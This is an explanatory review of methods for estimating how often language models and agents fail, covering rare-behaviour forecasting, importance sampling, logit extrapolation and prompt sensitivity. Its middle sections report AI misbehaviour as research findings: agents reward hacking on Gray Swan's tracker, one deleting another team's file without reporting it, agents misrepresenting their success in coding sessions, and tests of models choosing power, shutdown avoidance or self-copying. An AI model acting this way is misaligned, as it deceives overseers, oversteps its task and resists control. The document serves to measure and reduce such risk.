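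Gemma does worse than GPT-OSS by every definition of failure, so a buyer who cared about these requests could safely prefer GPT-OSS. How much better GPT-OSS does depends on whether the buyer minds vague answers and gibberish.

Raising the temperature was an unreliable way to make models fail sooner. In a preliminary study, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main study, temperature made little difference to three of the models, and GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

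Broadwater concludes that tests with few runs can substantially understate risk. With three runs per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989, so they looked almost equally safe. The benchmark gives half marks to an answer that doesn't clearly refuse, and by that rule the results with 100 runs would give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. Running each prompt more often can't explain why the longer test found so many more failures, because an average over three runs per prompt is a noisier estimate of the same number and is as likely to be too low as too high. The gap is also too large to be chance, so something else probably differed between the two tests.

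Repeated runs are still the only way to find out how often a model fails on a particular prompt. A firm needs to know this if it wants to send the riskiest kinds of request to a person.

Broadwater also multiplies the failure rates by the number of requests, estimating about 19,500 failures per 100,000 requests for Gemma. This estimate would be right for a service whose users sent those 90 prompts equally often, and Broadwater says the estimates hold only for the operational profile tested. Firm 1's customers rarely ask for help with fraud or weapons, so Firm 1 can learn almost nothing about its own failure rate from this figure.

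### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A deployed model will also receive queries that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how badly the model will do on the worst of them. They start from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query that the model refuses every time in a short test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000.

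The more queries users send, the higher the largest elicitation probability among them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to grow in a regular way. If p is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, then

−log p = C × n^(−r)

where C and r are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. In the following made-up example, the probability is 10⁻⁴ for one query in 100 and 10⁻³ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, so it shrinks by a quarter every time the number of queries grows tenfold:

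| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2% |

The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three types of distribution. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and check whether the resulting forecasts are accurate.

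To do this, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. They forecast from between 100 and 1,000 of these queries what would happen with up to 90,000 others, nearly three orders of magnitude more. For most of the tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because they could compute this without generating many answers. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test results instead of concentrating on the highest ones. These are the average errors, expressed as the factor by which a forecast was too high or too low:

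| What they forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 20 | 300 |

Many of these probabilities are so tiny that an error of a factor of 50 makes no practical difference. For example, it rarely matters whether a sentence has a chance of 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻²². The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while the simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

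A smaller experiment is more realistic because it used complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a keyword for the substance. Its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right three times out of four about whether that probability would exceed 50%. A developer could use forecasts this accurate to see that a problem is likely to appear, but they are too rough for a firm that needs to know how often it will.

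Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Each prompt can be thought of as a possible application, including ones a developer hasn't seen. Under each prompt, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one of the two options was for the model to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When no system prompt in the test sample had made the model favour that option, forecasts of the highest probability of the model choosing it under any prompt in the larger set were off by 14 percentage points on average.

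So a developer might be able to estimate how badly the worst of many applications will behave before any customer has built one. This would work only if the customers' system prompts resembled the invented ones, and the researchers warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behavior in other settings.

All these forecasts assume that the queries in use come from the same distribution as the queries in the test. In the experiments this was true by design, since one model wrote both sets. The constants C and r therefore depend on the queries as much as on the model being tested. If the queries had been less varied, the highest probabilities might have grown more slowly with the same model. Firm 1 could use the method on a sample of its own messages, but a forecast based on a developer's invented queries would not apply to those messages. A forecast for billions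 of queries would also go far beyond the range that Jones and colleagues could check.

### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

Estimating a very low failure rate takes even more tests than ruling out a higher one. Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% would take 10 million random samples. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) look for a method that needs fewer samples. "Five nines" is the engineering term for a success rate of 99.999%.

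Researchers took nine problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Three small models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) answered every version several times. The researchers took each model's most common answer to each version, and counted a failure if that answer was wrong or if there was a tie.

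The failures were concentrated in particular versions of each problem. In a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7. In one version, it repeatedly calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini had trouble multiplying 35 by 43, and 81% of its failures on another problem involved an area of 35. Qwen failed mostly on versions of a recipe with a single cup of water, because it converted cups into teaspoons without being asked to. A person writing test questions would be unlikely to guess any of these patterns.

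Kim and colleagues use this clustering to save samples. They begin with random versions of a problem and note which names and numbers appear in the failures. They then draw those values more often, and repeat this for ten rounds. The resulting sample contains far too many failures to give the true rate directly, so they weight each result to correct for this:

weight = probability of the input under the original distribution ÷ probability under the new one

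Suppose 1% of inputs contain an awkward number, and the model fails on 10% of these and on nothing else. Its true failure rate is 0.1%. In 10,000 random samples we would expect 10 failures, but could easily see 5 or 15. If we instead draw half of the samples from the awkward inputs, we would expect 500 failures. Each has a weight of 1% ÷ 50% = 0.02, so they count as 10 failures in 10,000, which is again 0.1%. This estimate will usually be within about 8% of the true rate. We still need the other half of the samples because we wouldn't know beforehand that the model never fails on the remaining inputs.

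The savings ranged from nothing to a factor of 156, and most were greater than two. The largest was for Gemini on the problem with the area of 35, with a vote among 16 answers. A vote among four gave hardly any saving on the same problem. A larger vote removes random slips and leaves the mistakes the model makes consistently, which are the ones that cluster. A firm that uses the model's first answer, as most chat services do, would save much less. The method also saved almost nothing on a problem that Gemini failed 2.6% of the time, where the failures were more spread out.

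This efficiency let the researchers distinguish between models that would all get perfect scores on an ordinary benchmark. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed in 0.025% of versions, Gemini in 0.033% and Qwen in 0.061%.

These rates assume that every name and number is equally likely, but real users probably ask about 1/2 much more often than 2/7. The weights can correct for this too. A firm that knows how often each number occurs in its own work can put those frequencies in the numerator of the formula to get a failure rate for its own operational profile. If 2/7 never came up, for example, most of gpt-oss-20b's failures on the juggling problem would disappear from the estimate.

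This method is the closest equivalent to an acceleration factor for language models. It converts a failure rate under deliberately difficult conditions into a rate for ordinary ones. The conversion is mathematically exact, but the tester must know how likely each input is, both in the test and in real use. A tester who generates problems from a template knows how likely each one is in the test and may be able to estimate how likely it is in real use. If the tester has instead written 500 tricky billing questions, both probabilities are unknown.

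### Extrapolating from a less safe version of the model

*Logit path extrapolation*, a method from 2026, stress-tests a model by altering the model itself instead of its input. Developers usually have versions of a model that have had less safety training, and these often do things that the finished model does very rarely. To choose each word, the method has one of these versions and the finished model score every possible next word, then takes a weighted average of their scores, called logits. The weight α is 0 for the less safe version alone and 1 for the finished model alone.

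The blended model complies with harmful requests less often as α rises. Once it complies less than half the time, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly with α, so a tester can extrapolate to predict the finished model's rate (α = 1). If the blend complies with a request 10% of the time at α = 0.4, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.8, the prediction for the finished model is 0.01%. Measuring the first three rates takes a few thousand runs, but seeing ten failures of the finished model would take about 100,000.

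The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and on a copy modified to remove its tendency to refuse. They took harmful requests that Qwen had refused 100 times out of 100 and used the method to identify which ones Qwen would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many runs. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but estimates that were ten times too high for every request would do equally well on this test.

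Each prediction refers to one fixed prompt rather than an operational profile, and the only thing that varies is the random choice of words.

The straight line resembles one from accelerated life testing, where the logarithm of a chip's failure rate is a straight line when plotted against 1 ÷ temperature. Chemistry explains the line for chips, but the line for language models is only an empirical finding. The two methods also share a weakness, because a hot chip may fail in a way that a cool one never would, and a less safe model may misbehave differently from the finished one. Suppose the less safe version of a billing model often promises refunds that don't exist, while the finished model's rare deception is to report that open disputes are closed. As the tester blends in more of the less safe version, false promises become more common, but false reports about disputes don't. The extrapolation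 would then miss the failure that Firm 2's customers will encounter.

### A ranking of models by how often they cheat

Stress tests can also provide part of a general failure profile. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Such cheating, also known as reward hacking, means satisfying a check on the work without doing the work properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that agents attempt each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

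A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. These are some of the results for the 20 models, from Gray Swan and from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
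| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences in score are strong evidence about the models. To average 62.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, so its score can't come from a few unusual ones. The small differences are much weaker evidence. The best model's score of 0.8% could come from cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, in which case a firm whose work resembled that scenario would have a serious problem with the model.

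Other tests of cheating give a similar ranking but different percentages. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, compared with 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In Gray Swan's test, Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. Both tests suggest that Claude models cheat much less than Grok, but neither percentage is a general cheating rate for Opus 5.5.

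How often a model cheats depends on its training and its environment. The UK's AI Safety Institute found that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in its cybersecurity tests (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). More capable models did not clearly cheat more, and the institute attributes much of the behaviour to how developers train their models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) reduced cheating by 87.7% by making the test environment harder to exploit. A firm that closed similar loopholes in its own systems might see a comparable drop without changing models.

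The tracker's percentages are not rates in use, because its scenarios exist to give agents an opportunity to cheat and all 25 count equally. Many real tasks offer no such opportunity. To estimate how often an agent will cheat at a firm, we would have to multiply its rate by the share of the firm's tasks that offer one:

| Share of tasks that offer a chance | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
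| 2% | 0.016% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 31% |

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan believes agents get such chances many times a day in ordinary work. How often this happens will differ from firm to firm. Records of real use can provide failure rates directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 coding sessions. OpenAI has also compared its own results on difficult prompts with what happens in production.

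A rough rate is enough for a firm to choose between these two models. It could read a few hundred of its agent's tasks and count how many offered a shortcut. If 2% did, the true share might easily be 1% or 4%, but GPT-6.2 Astra would still be the better choice unless the firm's own prompts and tools changed the two models' behaviour enough to close the nearly eightyfold gap.

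## Evidence from controlled changes of prompt and context

A tester can check whether a failure profile stays the same in another application by keeping the model and the questions fixed, changing the text around the questions and counting the failures again. If the failure rate barely changes, or changes equally for every model, a firm can still use the developer's figures. But the tester first needs to know how much the results vary when the same test is repeated.

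### Running the same prompt again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks. Depending on the combination, the best run solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the tasks than the worst. A two-point improvement in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

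Results on a single task vary much more between runs than the average does. An agent based on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. In five attempts it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so it both succeeded and failed at about 37% of them. These differences mostly cancel out over 500 tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a coding agent that uses the model GLM-5.1. The agent's overall score stayed close to 67 out of 100 in five runs, with a standard deviation below 1, but it passed 16 of the 32 test points in only some of the runs.

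Some models score more consistently than others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions, and the share of tasks whose score varied between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the variation, even though the model then always picks the word it scores highest. The usual explanation is that a chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from an AI company, traces it instead to how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, the order can change the result:

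(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Rounding errors usually make no visible difference to a model's output. But if two words are almost equally likely to come next, a small error can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where "know" had a probability of 50% and "have" 44% on one set-up, while on another "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. The researchers ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a small set of competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The variation disappeared with more precise arithmetic, which takes more memory and computing time.

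Removing every source of randomness makes an agent's results repeatable, but not necessarily reliable. An agent that would otherwise solve a task half the time will then either always solve it or always fail it, and a small change to the prompt may reverse the result. Temperature 0 can also make a model worse. With one of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

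Finding out which of two agents performs better can take many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three agents, each tested with two models, improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of the six pairings 52 times and scored the results on a million flights that the agents had not seen. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared pairings using only three runs of each, the weaker pairing scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that it would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent to detect the differences they saw.

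A failure rate is a probability, so a developer can estimate it by averaging over repeated runs. Variation between identical runs is therefore not evidence against a general failure profile, but a tester who runs each prompt only once can mistake chance for an effect of the prompt.

### Wording, format and the grader

Early studies suggested that trivial changes to a prompt could greatly affect a model's performance. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that rewording changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reviews this work and adds that larger models were not always more consistent across prompts.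 In one model family from 2023, the standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher for the largest model than for the smallest.

If these results still held, a failure profile measured with one prompt would be almost useless to anyone using a different one. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the effect came from the grading. Instead of grading a written answer, many older tests compared the probabilities the model gave to each option's label, such as "A" or "B", and took the most probable label as its choice. If a new template (the fixed wording into which the tester inserts each question) leads the model to begin with "The answer is", those probabilities may be a poor guide to the answer it would give. Other graders searched the text for an exact phrase and rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

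Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. They graded the answers both with the older methods and with a language model that compared each answer with the correct one. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the older method, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the older grader already recognised equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little between templates under either method.

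This is convincing for average scores, but less so for individual questions. People also graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. On GPQA, the difficult science benchmark, that share was 48%. Hua and colleagues treat the 73% as evidence of stability. That interpretation could suit a firm that handles thousands of different questions, because the gains and losses would roughly balance, but not a firm that gets the same few questions every day.

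Strict grading is also sometimes correct. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on the model Kimi-K2 to write function calls in XML instead of JSON (both are common data formats), and its accuracy fell to 0.1%. The agent often chose the right function but produced XML with mismatched tags, which a program can't read. A lenient judge might have accepted those answers, but software that depended on them would have failed.

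Replacing a rigid grader with a single language model removes one source of error but may add another, because the result can depend on which model is the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge whether 141 answers to safety prompts were acceptable. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the result.

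### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two commercial models from 2025 alongside several open ones on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They made changes that should not affect the correct answer, and a check of samples found that 99.8% kept all the necessary information. These are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most damaging change of each type:

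| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Extra quotation marks, spaces or lines | Added persona, emotion or explanation | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Rewording did little harm to any model except GPT-5, a result that mostly agrees with the findings of Hua and colleagues. Typos hurt every model by similar amounts, so a developer who tests only with clean text will probably underestimate how often a model fails for customers who type in a hurry. The smallest model in the table was by far the most sensitive to stray characters and added text.

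The figures probably exaggerate the effect somewhat. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once and report the worst change of each type, so a low score due to chance can look like sensitivity to the change. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning. For Opus 4.5, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss caused by typos and similar changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Sensitivity to clean rewording is now small for many models, at least in their average scores. Hua and colleagues found little sensitivity even in models from 2024, so some of the apparent decline since 2023 comes from better grading. Progress is also uneven. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares 50 open models from six families and finds that no family is consistently the least sensitive. Rabanser and colleagues' prompt robustness scores still showed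 large drops on GAIA for several agents based on models from 2026.

A tester can't detect sensitivity to a prompt's wording by repeating one prompt. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked important genes from a fixed dataset. Two similar prompts each gave nearly the same list every time they were repeated, but one prompt's list differed from the other's. The prompts differed slightly in what they emphasized, so part of the difference between the lists may have been a reasonable response to the instructions.

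### System prompts, long contexts and conversations

Most of these experiments change how someone asks a question, whereas a firm's system prompt also gives the model a role, rules and facts. The closest test in Brittlebench adds a persona, emotion or explanation to the prompt, which lowered Opus 4.5's score by less than 2 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by nearly 15.

Real system prompts could have larger effects because they often change what counts as a correct answer. Suppose Firm 1 tells the model to discuss refunds only after the customer has given an account number. A helpful answer about refunds that would pass the developer's test is a failure here if the customer hasn't given the number. The developer couldn't have found this failure by rewording its own questions, but it could measure how often the model breaks rules of this type. Firm 1 could use that rate if its rule resembled the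 ones tested.

Long tasks create another difficulty because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold has to remove or summarise older material as the limit approaches. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe an experiment by Lewis (2026), who kept the model and 169 programming tasks fixed and changed only how the scaffold managed the context. Under a tight limit, this change raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72, so the failure rate fell from 75% to 57%. The improvement carried over to three other models. This is encouraging for a general profile, because a developer could measure such an effect on one model and expect a similar one on the next.

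Conversations are harder to control than single questions. The user's next message depends on the model's last reply, so two models that start with the same message soon face different conversations. A tester can avoid this by giving each model the same written history and grading only the next reply. But that history will contain replies the model would not have written, so the test may miss how a model builds on its own mistakes.

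Raj and colleagues, summarising earlier research, say that agents often contradict themselves from one turn to the next, especially when the context nears its limit or the user has left out details. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that newer models need fewer carefully chosen examples in the prompt but can still be sensitive to the structure of a conversation, the requested output format and the available tools. Neither gives a rate that Firm 1 could use to convert a result for single questions into one for ten-turn conversations, so the firm would have to grade whole conversations of its own.

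### The same model in a different scaffold

Bjarnason and colleagues' results also show how much a scaffold can matter. Two of their models were Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview, both trained for programming. One scaffold, nano-agent, was the researchers' own simple design. The other, R2E-Gym, was the one DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. These are the shares of tasks each model failed, at its recommended temperature:

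| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 36.5% | 65.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 68.6% | 65.6% |

A buyer who tested Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview only in R2E-Gym would conclude that they were equally good, but in nano-agent Devstral-2 fails about half as often. Each failure rate is an average of ten runs on 500 tasks, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Other scaffolds seem more interchangeable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report on HarnessTax, a 2026 study that paired seven models with three widely used coding agents and found that the choice of agent affected cost far more than success. The best pairing succeeded in 97.8% of its attempts on one of the two benchmarks, so those tasks may have been too easy to reveal differences. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's own experiment, switching to a larger model improved the results of all three agents on average, but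 one of them, pi, gained more than twice as much as the others.

Changes to an agent's surroundings can matter more than changes to its instructions. When Raj and colleagues reworded the instructions, two agents usually got the same result as before, and pairs of attempts agreed 75% to 90% of the time. When the researchers instead moved each programming task's description into an issue-tracking tool, so that the agent had to fetch it, the Kimi-K2 agent's accuracy dropped to 25%. It used much the same mix of actions as before, but in a different order. Connecting a model to a firm's own billing software is this sort of change, and a developer who tests only different wordings will miss its effects.

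### Splitting the variance into model, prompt and interaction

Whether a profile carries over depends less on how much prompts matter than on whether they matter in the same way for every model. We can see this by splitting the variance of the failure rates into parts. Suppose a developer tests two models with two templates:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 10% | 7% |
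| Model B | 7% | 6% | 6.5% |
| Average | 5.5% | 8% | 6.75% |

The models' averages are each 0.25 percentage points away from the overall average of 6.75%. The templates' averages are each 1.25 points away from it. If these were the only effects, we would expect model A to fail 6.75 + 0.25 − 1.25 = 5.75% of the time under template 1. It actually fails 4% of the time, which is 1.75 points less. The other three results are also 1.75 points away from what we would expect, and this remainder is the interaction. Squaring each distance gives its variance:

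| Source | Distance from expectation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1% |
| Template | 1.25 | 1.56 | 33% |
| Interaction | 1.75 | 3.06 | 65% |

Neither model is more reliable in general. A is the better choice for a firm that uses template 1, and B for a firm that uses template 2. B's average is better by half a percentage point, so a firm that uses template 1 would choose the wrong model if it compared only the averages.

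Suppose instead that model A fails 4% and 6% of the time under templates 1 and 2, and model B fails 7% and 9%. The template still matters, but there is no interaction. A's failure rate is 3 percentage points lower than B's under both templates, and switching to template 2 raises both models' rates by 2 points. If a third model failed 5% of the time under template 1, we could reasonably predict 7% under template 2 without testing it.

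The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure failure rates. If a template doubles every model's failure rate, one model might go from 2% to 4% and another from 10% to 20%. In percentage points, this is partly an interaction, because the second model's rate rises by 10 points and the first's by only 2. On a logarithmic scale there is no interaction, and a firm can predict the new rate by doubling the old one. A tester should therefore look for a simple rule like this before concluding that a profile doesn't carry over.

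Chance can also produce an apparent interaction. In the first example, switching templates adds 6 points for model A and subtracts 1 for model B, a difference of 7 points. With 1,000 independent runs in each of the four cells, this difference has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the interaction is almost certainly real. With 100 runs per cell, the standard error would be 5 points, and the developer couldn't be sure the interaction was real.

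The same calculation for Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview attributes 39% of the variance to the model, 24% to the scaffold and 37% to the interaction between them. These shares would differ for other models and scaffolds, and one of the two models had been trained in one of the scaffolds. Still, the result shows that a large interaction can occur in real agents.

### Interactions with the question and the judge

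A full analysis also includes the questions. Messing describes each result as a sum:

result = overall average + question + prompt + model + interactions between pairs of these + chance

Temperature and the judge can be added in the same way, and a scaffold counts as a kind of prompt. For MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance of the overall score. All the terms involving the prompt accounted for only 2.7%, and average accuracy under four prompts ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) argues that prompts also mattered little in its tests, even counting their interaction with the model. In cases like these, a developer's average score would carry over fairly well to other prompts.

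Romanou and colleagues, by contrast, attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt. They look at whether each answer is right, while Messing looks at the average over many questions. Suppose that, for 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, each new prompt makes the answer right or wrong as if by a separate coin toss. Correctness is then unpredictable on a fifth of the questions, but the overall score typically moves by only 0.7 percentage points. Romanou and colleagues also included typos among their prompt changes, and because they ran each prompt only once, their estimate of the prompt's effect includes chance variation.

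Sadrieh's measurements suggest that changing the prompt template mainly changes which questions a model gets right. Across four models, the interaction between template and question made up 54% of the variability on each question, and on two of the tasks it exceeded 70%. Hardly any template was the best or the worst for every question. A firm can't solve the problem by searching for the single best prompt, because a prompt that corrects some answers will usually make others wrong.

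A new prompt can therefore leave a benchmark score unchanged and still raise the model's failure rate for a firm, if the model starts failing on the questions that the firm's customers ask most.

An average can also hide interactions with the judge. In Messing's safety test, the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance by itself, but its interaction with the choice of judge accounted for 12%. Someone who compared only the average ratings for each wording would have concluded that the wording didn't matter.

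### A statistical test of consistency

Raj and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent behaves the same way under equivalent prompts. The tester runs each task with the original prompt and several variants, then compares every pair of results. If there are four results, three passes and one failure, three of the six pairs agree and the task scores 0.5. The average over all M tasks is the agent's consistency, U. The test statistic is

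T = √M × (U − 1) ÷ s

where s is the standard deviation of the tasks' scores. If T is below −1.645, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the agent is perfectly consistent, with a nominal 5% risk of doing so wrongly.

If 10 of 100 tasks score 0.5 and the other 90 score 1, U is 0.95, s is about 0.15 and T is about −3.3, so the agent fails the test. When d tasks out of a large number show the same amount of disagreement, T is roughly −√d, so three such tasks are enough for an agent to fail, whether the benchmark has 50 tasks or 5,000. T is undefined if every task scores 1, because s is then zero. Almost no agent will be perfectly consistent anyway, since even identical prompts give different results. A buyer would learn more from U and the uncertainty around it.

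Their second test is more useful for separating the effect of a prompt from chance. It compares the sequences of actions an agent takes, and it requires several runs of the original prompt as well as several runs of changed ones. With any suitable measure of how similar two runs are, the tester calculates

difference = similarity among original runs + similarity among changed runs − 2 × similarity between original and changed runs

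where each similarity is an average over pairs. If all three averages are 0.8, the difference is zero. The agent varies, but no more than it does without a change of prompt. If the similarity between original and changed runs is only 0.6, the difference is 0.4, and the change of prompt has had an effect of its own. The tester then averages over many tasks to check that the difference isn't chance.

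Both tests assume that the variants mean the same thing. In one of the paper's examples, an agent solved a task but failed it when the prompt began with "How are you doing today?". The greeting doesn't change the task, though one success and one failure aren't enough to show that it caused the failure. Repeated paraphrasing is riskier because each pass may lose a detail. Accuracy fell gradually as the researchers increased the number of passes from three to ten, and errors in the paraphrases could explain some of that decline.

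### Choosing between many prompts and one

One remedy is to test with many prompts and publish the whole range of results. This protects a buyer from a score that a developer obtained with one lucky template. It also allows a more honest margin of error. For one model, leaving out the choice of judge, Messing's formula amounts to

variance of the estimated failure rate = B ÷ m + P ÷ t + I ÷ (m × t) + W ÷ (m × t × K)

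Here m is the number of questions, t is the number of prompts and K is the number of runs of each combination. B is the variance between questions, P the variance between prompts, I the variance from the interaction of question and prompt, and W the variance between identical runs. Adding questions does not reduce P ÷ t. If failure rates differ between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a test with one prompt has an error of about 2 points however many questions it uses, while a test with four prompts could reduce that to 1 point.

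In Messing's MMLU experiment, the best plan was to use all the available questions first and then add prompts. With larger budgets, this plan had about half the error of using every question with a single prompt. Running each question three times for the same money gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best plan.

The disadvantage of an average is that a firm uses only one system prompt. Model A's average failure rate was 7%, but a firm using template 2 would see 10%. The range also depends on the tester's choice of prompts. The worst of 100 prompts will usually have a higher failure rate than the worst of ten. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes an objection by Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) that two models with the same spread can behave differently. One may give the same wrong answer under every template while the other gives a different wrong answer each time.

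Developers can also train a model to be less sensitive to wording. During training, a model's parameters change a little after each batch of examples, and Sadrieh found that different wordings of the same task pushed 57% of the parameters in opposite directions. Methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variance on individual questions when all of a model's parameters were trained, with little loss of accuracy. Training on more paraphrases alone improved accuracy but did not reliably make answers more consistent. Resolving the conflicts in training would help every customer at once, but a firm that buys access to a finished model usually can't do this itself.

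The other approach is to treat the prompt and scaffold as part of the system under test. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend this for agents, with repeated attempts at each task. It removes the problem of interaction for that system, because the firm tests the exact combination it will use, but the results may not apply to other systems. Five models in four scaffolds make 20 systems, which would need 1,040 runs on a single task at 52 runs each. A developer can reduce this work by publishing a failure profile for one recommended scaffold, which customers who keep that scaffold can use with fewer corrections.

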